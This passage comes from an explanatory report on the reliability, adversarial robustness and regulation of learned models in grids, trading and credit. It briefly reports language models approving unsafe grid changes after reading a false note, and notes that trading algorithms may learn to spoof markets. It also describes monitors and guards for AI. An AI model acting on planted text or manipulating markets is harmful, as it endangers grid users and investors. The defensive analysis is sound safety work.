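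Aircraft have even stricter limits. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights. Testing until a single failure occurred would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Running copies in parallel would also shorten a grid test, since 100 copies accumulate 300,000 hours in 125 days. But if they all monitor the same grid through the same summer, they receive nearly the same inputs, and most of those hours add no new evidence.

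Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for *t*₀ hours without failure. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 34 years without a failure, the chance of another 34 is only 50%. Justifying more confidence would require other evidence, such as a long record from very similar systems.

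Equipment that acts on demand is much easier to test, because a computer can simulate 3,000 faults without waiting for them to happen. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made very large tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the equipment's responses are accurate.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the switch, and the same failure limit applies to the software in it. However, Ladkin and Littlewood point out that IEC 61508 does not require developers to demonstrate that their software meets that limit. The standard recommends development methods instead, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that experts still disagreed about what following those methods proves. A label such as "SIL 2 software" may therefore be a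 better description of how developers built a program than of how often it fails.

### Why these statistics don't cover an attacker

Dong and colleagues define the failure probability of a classifier as

$$\lambda = \int \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is misclassified}]\;\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx,$$

where Op(*x*) describes how often each input *x* occurs in use, and the bold 1 equals one for an input that the model gets wrong and zero otherwise. (Here λ is a probability per input, not a rate per hour.) A random test estimates λ for the inputs that normally occur. An attacker changes Op by choosing inputs that the model gets wrong. If the model fails on one input in a billion, λ is 10⁻⁹ in ordinary use, but it is 1 for someone who can find and submit that input every time. Thirty-four failure-free years would be excellent evidence about the first number and none about the second.

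Ladkin and Littlewood insist that, even without an attacker, future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones. Their example is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives one particular combination of inputs. That combination doesn't appear in the operating records, but a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, and the software stops doing its job. An adversarial example is a similar trigger, but one that the software's designers neither built in nor documented.

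Suppose tests show a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, and an attacker then succeeds once a year. The total failure rate is about 12 times the tested one. Nobody can estimate the rate of attacks as they would the rate of hardware faults, because attackers choose when to act and learn from what worked. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about attacks. The most useful one is that an attacker with stated powers cannot cause the accident even if the model gives the wrong answer. Saman Zonouz, a power systems security researcher, takes this approach in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). His goal is a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails or is compromised.

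### Two models are not two independent safeguards

An obvious precaution is to add a second model and act only if both agree. If each is wrong with probability 0.01 and their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases. But suppose that a share β of each model's failures comes from a common cause that makes both fail. With *p* as each model's failure probability, both fail with probability

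$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2.$$

| Share of failures in common | Both models fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |

If 10% of failures are common to both models, shared failures contribute 0.001 to the probability that both fail, and independent failures contribute less than 0.0001, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared failures. Making each model ten times as reliable would then reduce joint failures only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if their errors were independent.

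Experience with ordinary software gives little reason to expect independent failures. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of the same program each processed a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of them, and coincident failures were far more common than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on half of those and on no others. Each program fails on 0.5% of all inputs, so independence would predict that both fail on 1 input in 40,000. In fact both fail on 1 in 400, even though they share no code and fail independently on each hard input. For a stability classifier, the hard inputs are probably grids very close to their limit, where a wrong answer also matters most.

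Testing can't easily rule out a small rate of shared failures. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the programs fail independently and estimate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Two models are more likely to fail together under attack, because a perturbation that misleads one can also mislead the other. The chance that the second model fails when the first has been misled is the transfer rate, however rarely either fails in ordinary use. Stevinson and colleagues found that this rate was highest when all the inputs were correlated, as they are on a power grid. Using different training data, model types and sensors may lower the rate, but a utility would have to measure it with perturbations designed to fool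 both models at once.

### Protecting what goes into a model

Authentication uses cryptography to show that a reading came from a particular meter and that nobody changed it on the way. It would stop someone from altering prices between a broker and a trader, as in the study by Nehemya and colleagues. It can't detect a meter that measures wrongly or a misleading order placed by a real trader. It also wouldn't have flagged the false report of explosions at the White House, because the report came from the Associated Press's real account.

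Plausibility checks, such as the residual test in state estimation, miss false readings that agree with each other. They also miss some errors in the records of how a grid is built. Xia (2026) notes in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that such tests find gross errors, like the wrong status for a switch, but not small ones, like a single customer recorded on the wrong phase.

A second source of measurements can catch what these checks miss if it is independent of the first. Xia simulated a local grid with 26 solar plants and 1,654 requests to let some of them export more power. Roughly half of the requests would have pushed a voltage above the limit of 1.05 p.u. One checking program ran a full physical calculation and a test for bad data, but used the same information as the program that made the request. When that information was false, it approved 95% of the unsafe requests. A second checker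 also compared the result with readings from customers' electricity meters, which arrived by another route, and approved 3.1%.

The second checker also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of which would have brought a voltage within 1% of the limit. Xia deliberately used requests close to the limit, so a working grid would probably see fewer such rejections. Comparing the extra readings separately worked better than adding them to the general state estimate, where a few good readings are weighed against many false ones. When Xia adjusted the two methods to reject equally many safe requests, the separate comparison let through 8% of the unsafe ones, while the general estimate let through 32%. Attacks designed against the separate comparison still got 20% of unsafe requests through, so the 3.1% doesn't apply to an attacker who knows about the defence.

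### Limiting what a model can do

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models Are Central to AI Assurance*, suggest surrounding a learned component with guards and several layers of defence. A common design adds a simple backup controller, which engineers can analyse completely, and a monitor that hands over to it when the system nears a limit. (One of the designs that ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers is a safety function without AI that guards equipment under AI control.)

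The handover has to start early enough to finish before the error exceeds its limit. In the voltage loop described earlier, an error grew by 5% a step when nothing corrected it. If the voltage must stay within 0.10 p.u. of its target and the handover takes five steps, the error can grow by 28% during the handover, so the monitor must act before the error reaches 0.078 p.u. If the learned controller is pushing the voltage the wrong way, the monitor must act sooner. This design catches bad control whatever its cause, but it doesn't help if the monitor reads the same false voltage as the controller.

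Limits on each action cover that case because they hold for any input. A controller that can disconnect at most 50 MW at a time can't black out a region with one decision, but it could with twenty in a row. Similarly, 100 controllers that each move 5 MW can together move 500 MW. The limits must therefore also cover totals and speed. Xia tests a related measure, which applies a quarter or half of a requested change first and compares the grid's response with the prediction. This can reveal that the records are wrong, but it doesn't work for actions that can't be divided, such as opening a circuit breaker.

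Some protection works without knowledge of the model. A relay disconnects an overloaded line no matter which program caused the overload. It protects the line better than the grid, as the 2003 blackout showed. Xia also tested language models that propose changes to a grid. The models often compared the data with independent meters without being told to, but a false note or an error in the records still led them to approve unsafe changes. A checker that the models couldn't bypass blocked nearly all of those changes.

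Trading firms can limit position sizes, the prices a program will accept and the amount it may lose, while an exchange can halt the whole market. A minimum price might have made the mutual fund's program pause in May 2010, at the risk of leaving the fund without the hedge it wanted. Loss limits catch sudden errors better than slow ones. The perturbation in the earlier example cost 0.1% of the account a day, so a daily loss limit of 1% would never stop it, while a 5% limit on the total loss would stop it after about 51 days. Halts take effect only after prices have moved, and stopping one market may not steady the others, as the 2010 crash showed.

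Human review can catch errors that no designer anticipated, such as a forecast that makes no sense on a public holiday. It works for a loan application or tomorrow's generation schedule, where the reviewer has minutes or hours to think. Cassiadoro and colleagues explain that it is weaker in a grid emergency because a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, and because some critical tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career. A person who approves a model's advice under those conditions may do little to catch its errors.

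### Trials, monitoring and retraining

A cautious rollout gives the model more influence in stages. It runs first on past data, then on live data with nobody seeing its answers, which engineers call shadow mode. It may then advise staff, and only after that, if ever, act within narrow limits. Each stage should have a written condition for moving on and another for going back. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that a grid's monitoring and fallback are part of its design, so a utility should build them before the first live trial.

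Monitors have to look for early signs of trouble, such as inputs outside the operating domain, disagreement with a slower simulation, or a shift in how often the model raises an alarm, because accidents should be too rare to reveal a decline quickly. Suppose a model should catch 99% of dangerous conditions, its true rate has fallen to 97%, and 20 such conditions occur each year. The expected number of misses rises from one to three every five years, a change that would take years to notice. The failure statistics are also complete only if somebody detects every failure, and the pricing errors in Texas show that this doesn't always happen.

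Rollback, or returning to an earlier version of the model, works well when an update introduced the fault. It works less well against an adversarial example, because the earlier version learned from much the same data and the same perturbation may also cause it to fail. The grid may also have changed since that version was current. The safest fallback is a procedure that needs no learned model, which staff must practise to be able to use it under pressure.

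Evidence of a model's reliability from before retraining no longer covers the retrained model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that any repair to a program can introduce a new fault, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can restore confidence. This applies even more strongly to retraining, which changes all the parameters at once. If a firm retrains a model every month, each version runs for about 730 hours. A month without failures rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates worse than about one every ten days.

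A record of successful retrainings is only modest evidence that the next one will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successful retrainings that is 92%, which leaves about a one in twelve chance that the next version falls short. Firms that retrain often therefore need a large automatic test for each version and protection that doesn't depend on the model.

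### An advisory voltage-stability model

Suppose a utility wants a learned model to warn its operators about voltage instability. Every five minutes, the model reads the state of the grid and predicts which possible faults would make the voltage collapse. If it finds one, operators have time to start a generator or reduce the flow on a line. The New England classifier would be unsuitable because it works in the seconds after a fault, which leaves no time to advise operators. A conventional simulation checks the same faults as the model, but more slowly. All the rates below are invented for illustration.

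The main hazard is that the grid is vulnerable and nobody in the control room knows. The utility expects 20 vulnerable periods a year, and the dangerous fault happens in 1 of every 200, or once in ten years. If people will tolerate one collapse in 1,000 years, the precautions may fail in at most 1% of these events. The utility allows half of that 1% for staff who receive a warning but don't act in time, and half for cases in which no warning appears.

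The risk is much lower if the model may add warnings but may never cancel one from the simulation. A dangerous case then goes without a warning only if both fail. Suppose that the simulation is wrong or too late in 5% of dangerous cases, and that the model misses 2%. If the errors are independent, both fail in 0.1% of dangerous cases, well within the limit of 0.5%. If a tenth of the model's misses have a cause that also defeats the simulation, both fail in 0.29%, which is still within the limit. If half do, both fail in 1.04%, which is too high. The utility should therefore investigate what the two have in common, such as their measurements and grid records, before spending more on the model's accuracy.

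To show a miss rate below 2% with 95% confidence, the model must catch about 150 unstable cases without missing any. If it misses five, the test must include about 530 unstable cases. The New England classifier missed five on its 1,000 validation records, so it would meet this target only if more than half of those records were unstable. The cases must come from separate simulations and represent the operating domain in realistic proportions. The utility should test false alarms in the same way.

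These tests don't cover false data, so the utility assumes that an attacker can make the model miss a dangerous event. If the simulation has its own measurements, it still fails in only 5% of cases, and the warning system stays within its limit as long as attacks affect no more than about 1 dangerous event in 22. If the simulation reads the same false data and fails 95% of the time, as Xia's first checker did, the figure is 1 in 440. Even the first figure is only limited reassurance, since an attacker would try to choose the dangerous moments, but separate measurements clearly help more than a slightly more robust model would. Adversarial tests and certificates can show how large a change the model withstands. The separate measurements must be accurate enough to detect any larger change.

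The model then runs in shadow mode, with its warnings hidden from operators, for a year that includes both summer and winter peaks. Engineers use this trial to check whether the real grid resembles the simulated cases and whether the model's inputs arrive complete and on time. The trial can't establish the miss rate, because 20 vulnerable periods without a miss would show only that the rate is below about 14%. If both checks pass, operators can start to see the warnings. The display shows "no assessment" rather than "stable" when the grid is outside the operating domain or when the meters disagree.

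The utility would withdraw the model if its results differed from the simulation's more often than in testing, and would reassess it after any retraining, new power station or major change to the network. It would also need a new safety case if it wanted to save time by simulating only the faults the model marked as dangerous. A single miss by the model would then leave the control room without a warning. The limit on the model's miss rate would fall from 2% to less than 0.5%, and an attacker would need to fool only the model.

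## What standards and regulators ask for

No law or standard sets a minimum robustness for learned models used in power grids, trading or credit, so the utility in the voltage example had to choose its own targets. Among the main binding rules for these industries, only the European Union's AI Act lists adversarial examples, and the duty that mentions them won't apply to grid and credit models until December 2027. The other rules mostly cover safeguards around the model, such as data checks, order limits and off switches.

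### Binding grid standards in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. They became mandatory in the United States in 2007, after the 2003 blackout showed the weakness of voluntary standards, and companies that break them can face large fines. None appears to cover the robustness of learned models. The standards specify what a control room must achieve, whatever software it uses.

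A transmission operator must assess the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes. The TOP-010 standard requires a procedure for judging the quality of the measurements and analysis behind that assessment. It also requires a monitor that warns staff if the alarm software fails, which FirstEnergy's control room lacked in 2003. A learned model used for the assessment would fall under the same standard, but the operator would set the criteria for good analysis. Two utilities might both comply even if one tested its model on perturbed readings and the other checked only average accuracy.

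NERC's cybersecurity standards restrict who can reach and change control-centre computers, and they protect data travelling between control centres. This makes false readings harder to insert, but the standards include no test of how a model responds to any that get through.

A November 2024 NERC white paper addresses AI in real-time grid operations, but utilities are not required to follow it. To make its advice mandatory, NERC would have to draft a standard, put it to an industry vote and win approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a process that usually takes years.

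### The CISA principles

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives grid operators more recent and more detailed advice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the switches in a substation. The principles are voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

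The agencies' firmest position is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They expect companies to use language models mainly in business offices, perhaps on data exported from the control network. They are less concerned about small predictive models, which some local controllers already run for tasks such as load balancing.

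This division is sensible but limited, because the type of model is a poor guide to robustness. The New England voltage classifier, a small predictive network, misclassified more than half of the perturbed records. The agencies do warn that AI of any kind may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone.

The agencies mention adversarial inputs only briefly, as one of the attacks that operators should add to their threat models. They give no perturbation limit or minimum robust accuracy. They want operators to set thresholds at which a system falls back to conventional automation, but suggest no figures.

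Their own worked example describes an invented company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and data collection may use at most 80% of the network's capacity. But the only requirements for the model itself are that detection should be "reliable" and false alarms "rare". A company that copied this example would have no agreed way to decide whether the model was good enough to use.

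More usefully, CISA and its partners recommend logging every input and output, which would help a utility find out whether an altered reading caused a bad decision. They also want operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events, since a model that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. They advise keeping a person in the loop for models that control equipment directly, because problems can grow before anyone notices them. They acknowledge that most international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial equipment.

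### Rules for trading algorithms

European rules on trading algorithms are older and stricter. An EU regulation, RTS 6, has applied to investment firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Before using a new algorithm or substantially changing an old one, a firm must test that the algorithm behaves as intended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working in stressed markets. The first live use must stay within preset limits, such as limits on the size and number of orders. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

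RTS 6 sets numerical requirements for speed and capacity. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. A model can meet these requirements and still misread a 1% change in the order book.

The regulation doesn't list adversarial examples, though a supervisor could argue that a model misled by a few small orders is behaving in an unintended way. Firms must also watch their own orders for signs of market manipulation. This duty matters more if a learning algorithm can learn to spoof by itself, as Cartea and colleagues found in theory.

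In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It applies to brokers and dealers that have direct access to a market or give customers access. Their automatic controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. Each firm sets its own limits, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

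The first penalty under this rule followed a software failure at Knight Capital, a large American broker. In August 2012 its order system sent more than 4 million orders into the market while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined it $12 million. An update had accidentally reactivated old code, and no learned model was involved. But controls of this kind apply to the orders themselves, so they would also limit the damage from a model under adversarial attack.

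However, many small, normal-looking trades may never reach a limit. The rule covers securities but not futures, such as the contract at the centre of the 2010 crash. The futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed detailed rules for automated trading in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead.

### American and British guidance on bank models

From 2011 until April 2026, the main American guidance on bank models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. Its text also appears in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) from the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits. The guidance came close to recommending an adversarial test. Banks were to check, where appropriate, how a model responded to small input changes, because unexpectedly large changes in the output "can indicate an unstable model". They could also learn more by changing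 several inputs at once.

Changing several inputs at once matters most for models with many inputs. A bank that varied one input at a time would have judged the earlier linear model with 3,900 inputs very stable, and varying all the inputs at random would have helped only a little.

On 17 April 2026, the agencies withdrew SR 11-7 and issued the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Its sections on testing and validation no longer mention small input changes and don't mention adversarial inputs. They suggest testing on new data and later periods, comparing alternative assumptions, and checking data quality. The old guidance recommended reviewing every model at least once a year, whereas the new one leaves the timing to the bank.

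The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it amounts to an unsafe practice. The agencies wanted banks to concentrate on the models that matter most. A bank can still run the old tests, but its model-testing team can no longer cite the guidance when it asks for time to run them.

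The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It covers a credit model like those of Niewzwaag and colleagues, but it would not cover a trading agent built on GPT-4o mini. The newest systems therefore get the least specific advice, although the agencies expect each bank's general risk management to cover them. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, mentions a planned request for information on both kinds of AI. The guidance also excludes simple fixed rules, so a program that sells at 9% of trading volume would probably not count as a model.

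In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations for models in a statement called SS1/23. These took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The statement covers how a bank should identify, develop, independently check and limit its models, including AI models. It sets no perturbation limit and doesn't single out adversarial examples.

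### The Bank of England and autonomous agents

At a central banking forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 29 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. She added that it was probably unrealistic to have a person involved in every action these agents take. Six months earlier, CISA and its partners had recommended nearly the opposite for industrial control. The difference is partly because decisions that disconnect customers are rare in a control room, while a trading system may send thousands of orders a minute.

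Seers (2026) reports that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. It was also considering "enhanced recovery", in which one bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption. Breeden added that firms mostly used autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly.

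A market-wide switch could stop trading when each firm's activity looks normal but the combined effect is dangerous. The European rule, RTS 6, lets a firm stop only its own algorithm. American exchanges already halt all share trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. A price trigger like this is simple, but it also stops people from trading on real bad news. A switch that worked only when AI was at fault would need someone to establish the cause within minutes, but investigators took months to do that for the 2010 crash.

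In April the Bank of England told Parliament that it was running scenario analysis and simulations, and it rejected a committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In September its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

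In October the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published a new survey. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the main results for firms that answered in full:

| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
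| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

Nearly half of these firms already let agents act, but almost none let them act without restrictions. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in November that agents still had only a limited role in the functions on which the financial system depends. It wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

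The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The Bank has contributed to 12 recommended practices for AI from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators. None of this appears to have produced a binding rule for trading agents by December 2026. The simulations could still be valuable, because testing each firm's model separately can't show how the models react to one another.

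### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. It requires measures, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, so a bank that builds its own credit model is a provider. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

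For electricity, the high-risk category covers safety components used to manage and operate the supply, meaning parts that perform a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. An automatic load-shedding controller probably qualifies, while the price forecast that an aluminium plant uses to plan production does not. A demand forecast is harder to classify, because its errors would have to pass through staff and other software before causing any danger.

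For finance, the category includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but not fraud detection systems or trading models. These exclusions are odd from a robustness standpoint, since fraudsters and rival traders have more reason to mislead a model than most loan applicants do. The list makes more sense as protection for people's rights, because a wrong credit score can keep someone from getting a loan.

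The Act does not define "appropriate". A provider must tell users what level of robustness it has tested, but it can choose how large a perturbation to allow, how to measure its size and which attack method to use. European technical standards should provide more detail, and providers that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

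Delays to those standards were one reason the EU postponed the duties, which were due to apply to the listed grid and credit uses on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the deadline are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so Article 15 might not apply to an unchanged credit model for years.

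### Shared terms and methods of measurement

Some technical documents provide the vocabulary and methods that these rules lack. The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025 names and classifies attacks and defences. It is not binding and sets no pass mark, but a regulator or a customer could use its definitions in a contract.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. One property it covers is stability across a stated range of inputs, which the user has to choose. A certificate proves this kind of stability.

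The 2024 ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety describes possible designs and risks but imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a specification that would add some. An older standard, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. This recommendation covers only fault correction, so it doesn't settle whether a learned model may advise an operator or control a battery.

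### Whether rules should set a number

The table compares the texts addressed directly to operators and firms.

| Text | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Lists adversarial examples | Figures it sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC reliability standards | Grid owners and operators | In force | No | Grid assessment every 30 minutes |
| CISA principles | Nobody | Published | Yes, briefly | None for robustness |
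| RTS 6 | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm | In force | No | Alerts within 5 seconds, twice peak volume |
| Rule 15c3-5 | US brokers and dealers with market access | In force | No | None, the broker sets limits |
| US model-risk guidance | Nobody, aimed at large banks | Revised April 2026 | No | None for robustness |
| UK statement SS1/23 | Sets expectations for certain banks | In effect | No | None for robustness |
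| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 to grid and credit uses | Yes | None for robustness |

Regulators set numerical requirements for things they can count the same way at every firm, such as seconds and messages. Robustness is harder to regulate this way because the right perturbation limit depends on the input. A 1% error in a voltage reading is fairly small, but a 1% error in a share price is fifty times the change that misled the networks in the study by Nehemya and colleagues. Requiring high robust accuracy could also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and cause many false alarms in control rooms. If a rule named one standard attack, developers would tune their models to resist that particular attack.

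The pace of change is another argument for flexibility. Breeden said in a speech that the length of software task the best AI models could complete doubled about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, also said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that AI is developing faster than traditional regulation. The FCA, as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, still wants detailed rules in some areas but believes that in others "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore".

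The main argument against leaving robustness to operators is that they don't pay for most of the damage. Suppose separate measurements would cost a utility $3 million and remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $6 billion blackout. The expected benefit to society is $6 million, so the measurements are worth buying. But if the utility bears only 5% of the blackout's cost, its expected benefit is $300,000, so it has no financial reason to buy them.

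Discretion also makes it easy to claim robustness that a model doesn't have. Song and colleagues chose a perturbation limit large enough to make their classifier fail, and a vendor could just as easily set the limit low enough for its model to pass. Large utilities may have the staff to challenge such a claim, but even PJM had to drop a good forecast because it lacked people to maintain it. A vague duty is hard to enforce until an accident shows that the protection wasn't appropriate.

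A rule could tie its limit to something already measured instead of setting one universal number. RTS 6 does this with each firm's own peak volume. For a grid model, the limit could be based on the permitted error of its instruments. A common class of voltage transformer is allowed an error of up to 0.5%, or 0.005 p.u. at normal voltage. The rule could then require that errors of this size never change the model's answer, except when the grid is so close to its own limit that the true answer is uncertain. The smoothing certificate in the earlier example would not meet this requirement, because it covered only 0.0019 p.u. when every reading changed.

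Such a rule would protect against calibration faults but not against an attacker, who can change a reading by more than its normal error. To address attacks, regulators could require developers to publish the perturbation limit, the strongest attack tried and the resulting robust accuracy, without setting a pass mark. Buyers could then compare models tested in the same way. An order book has no equivalent of instrument error, so fixed limits on orders, positions and losses are easier to justify for trading models.
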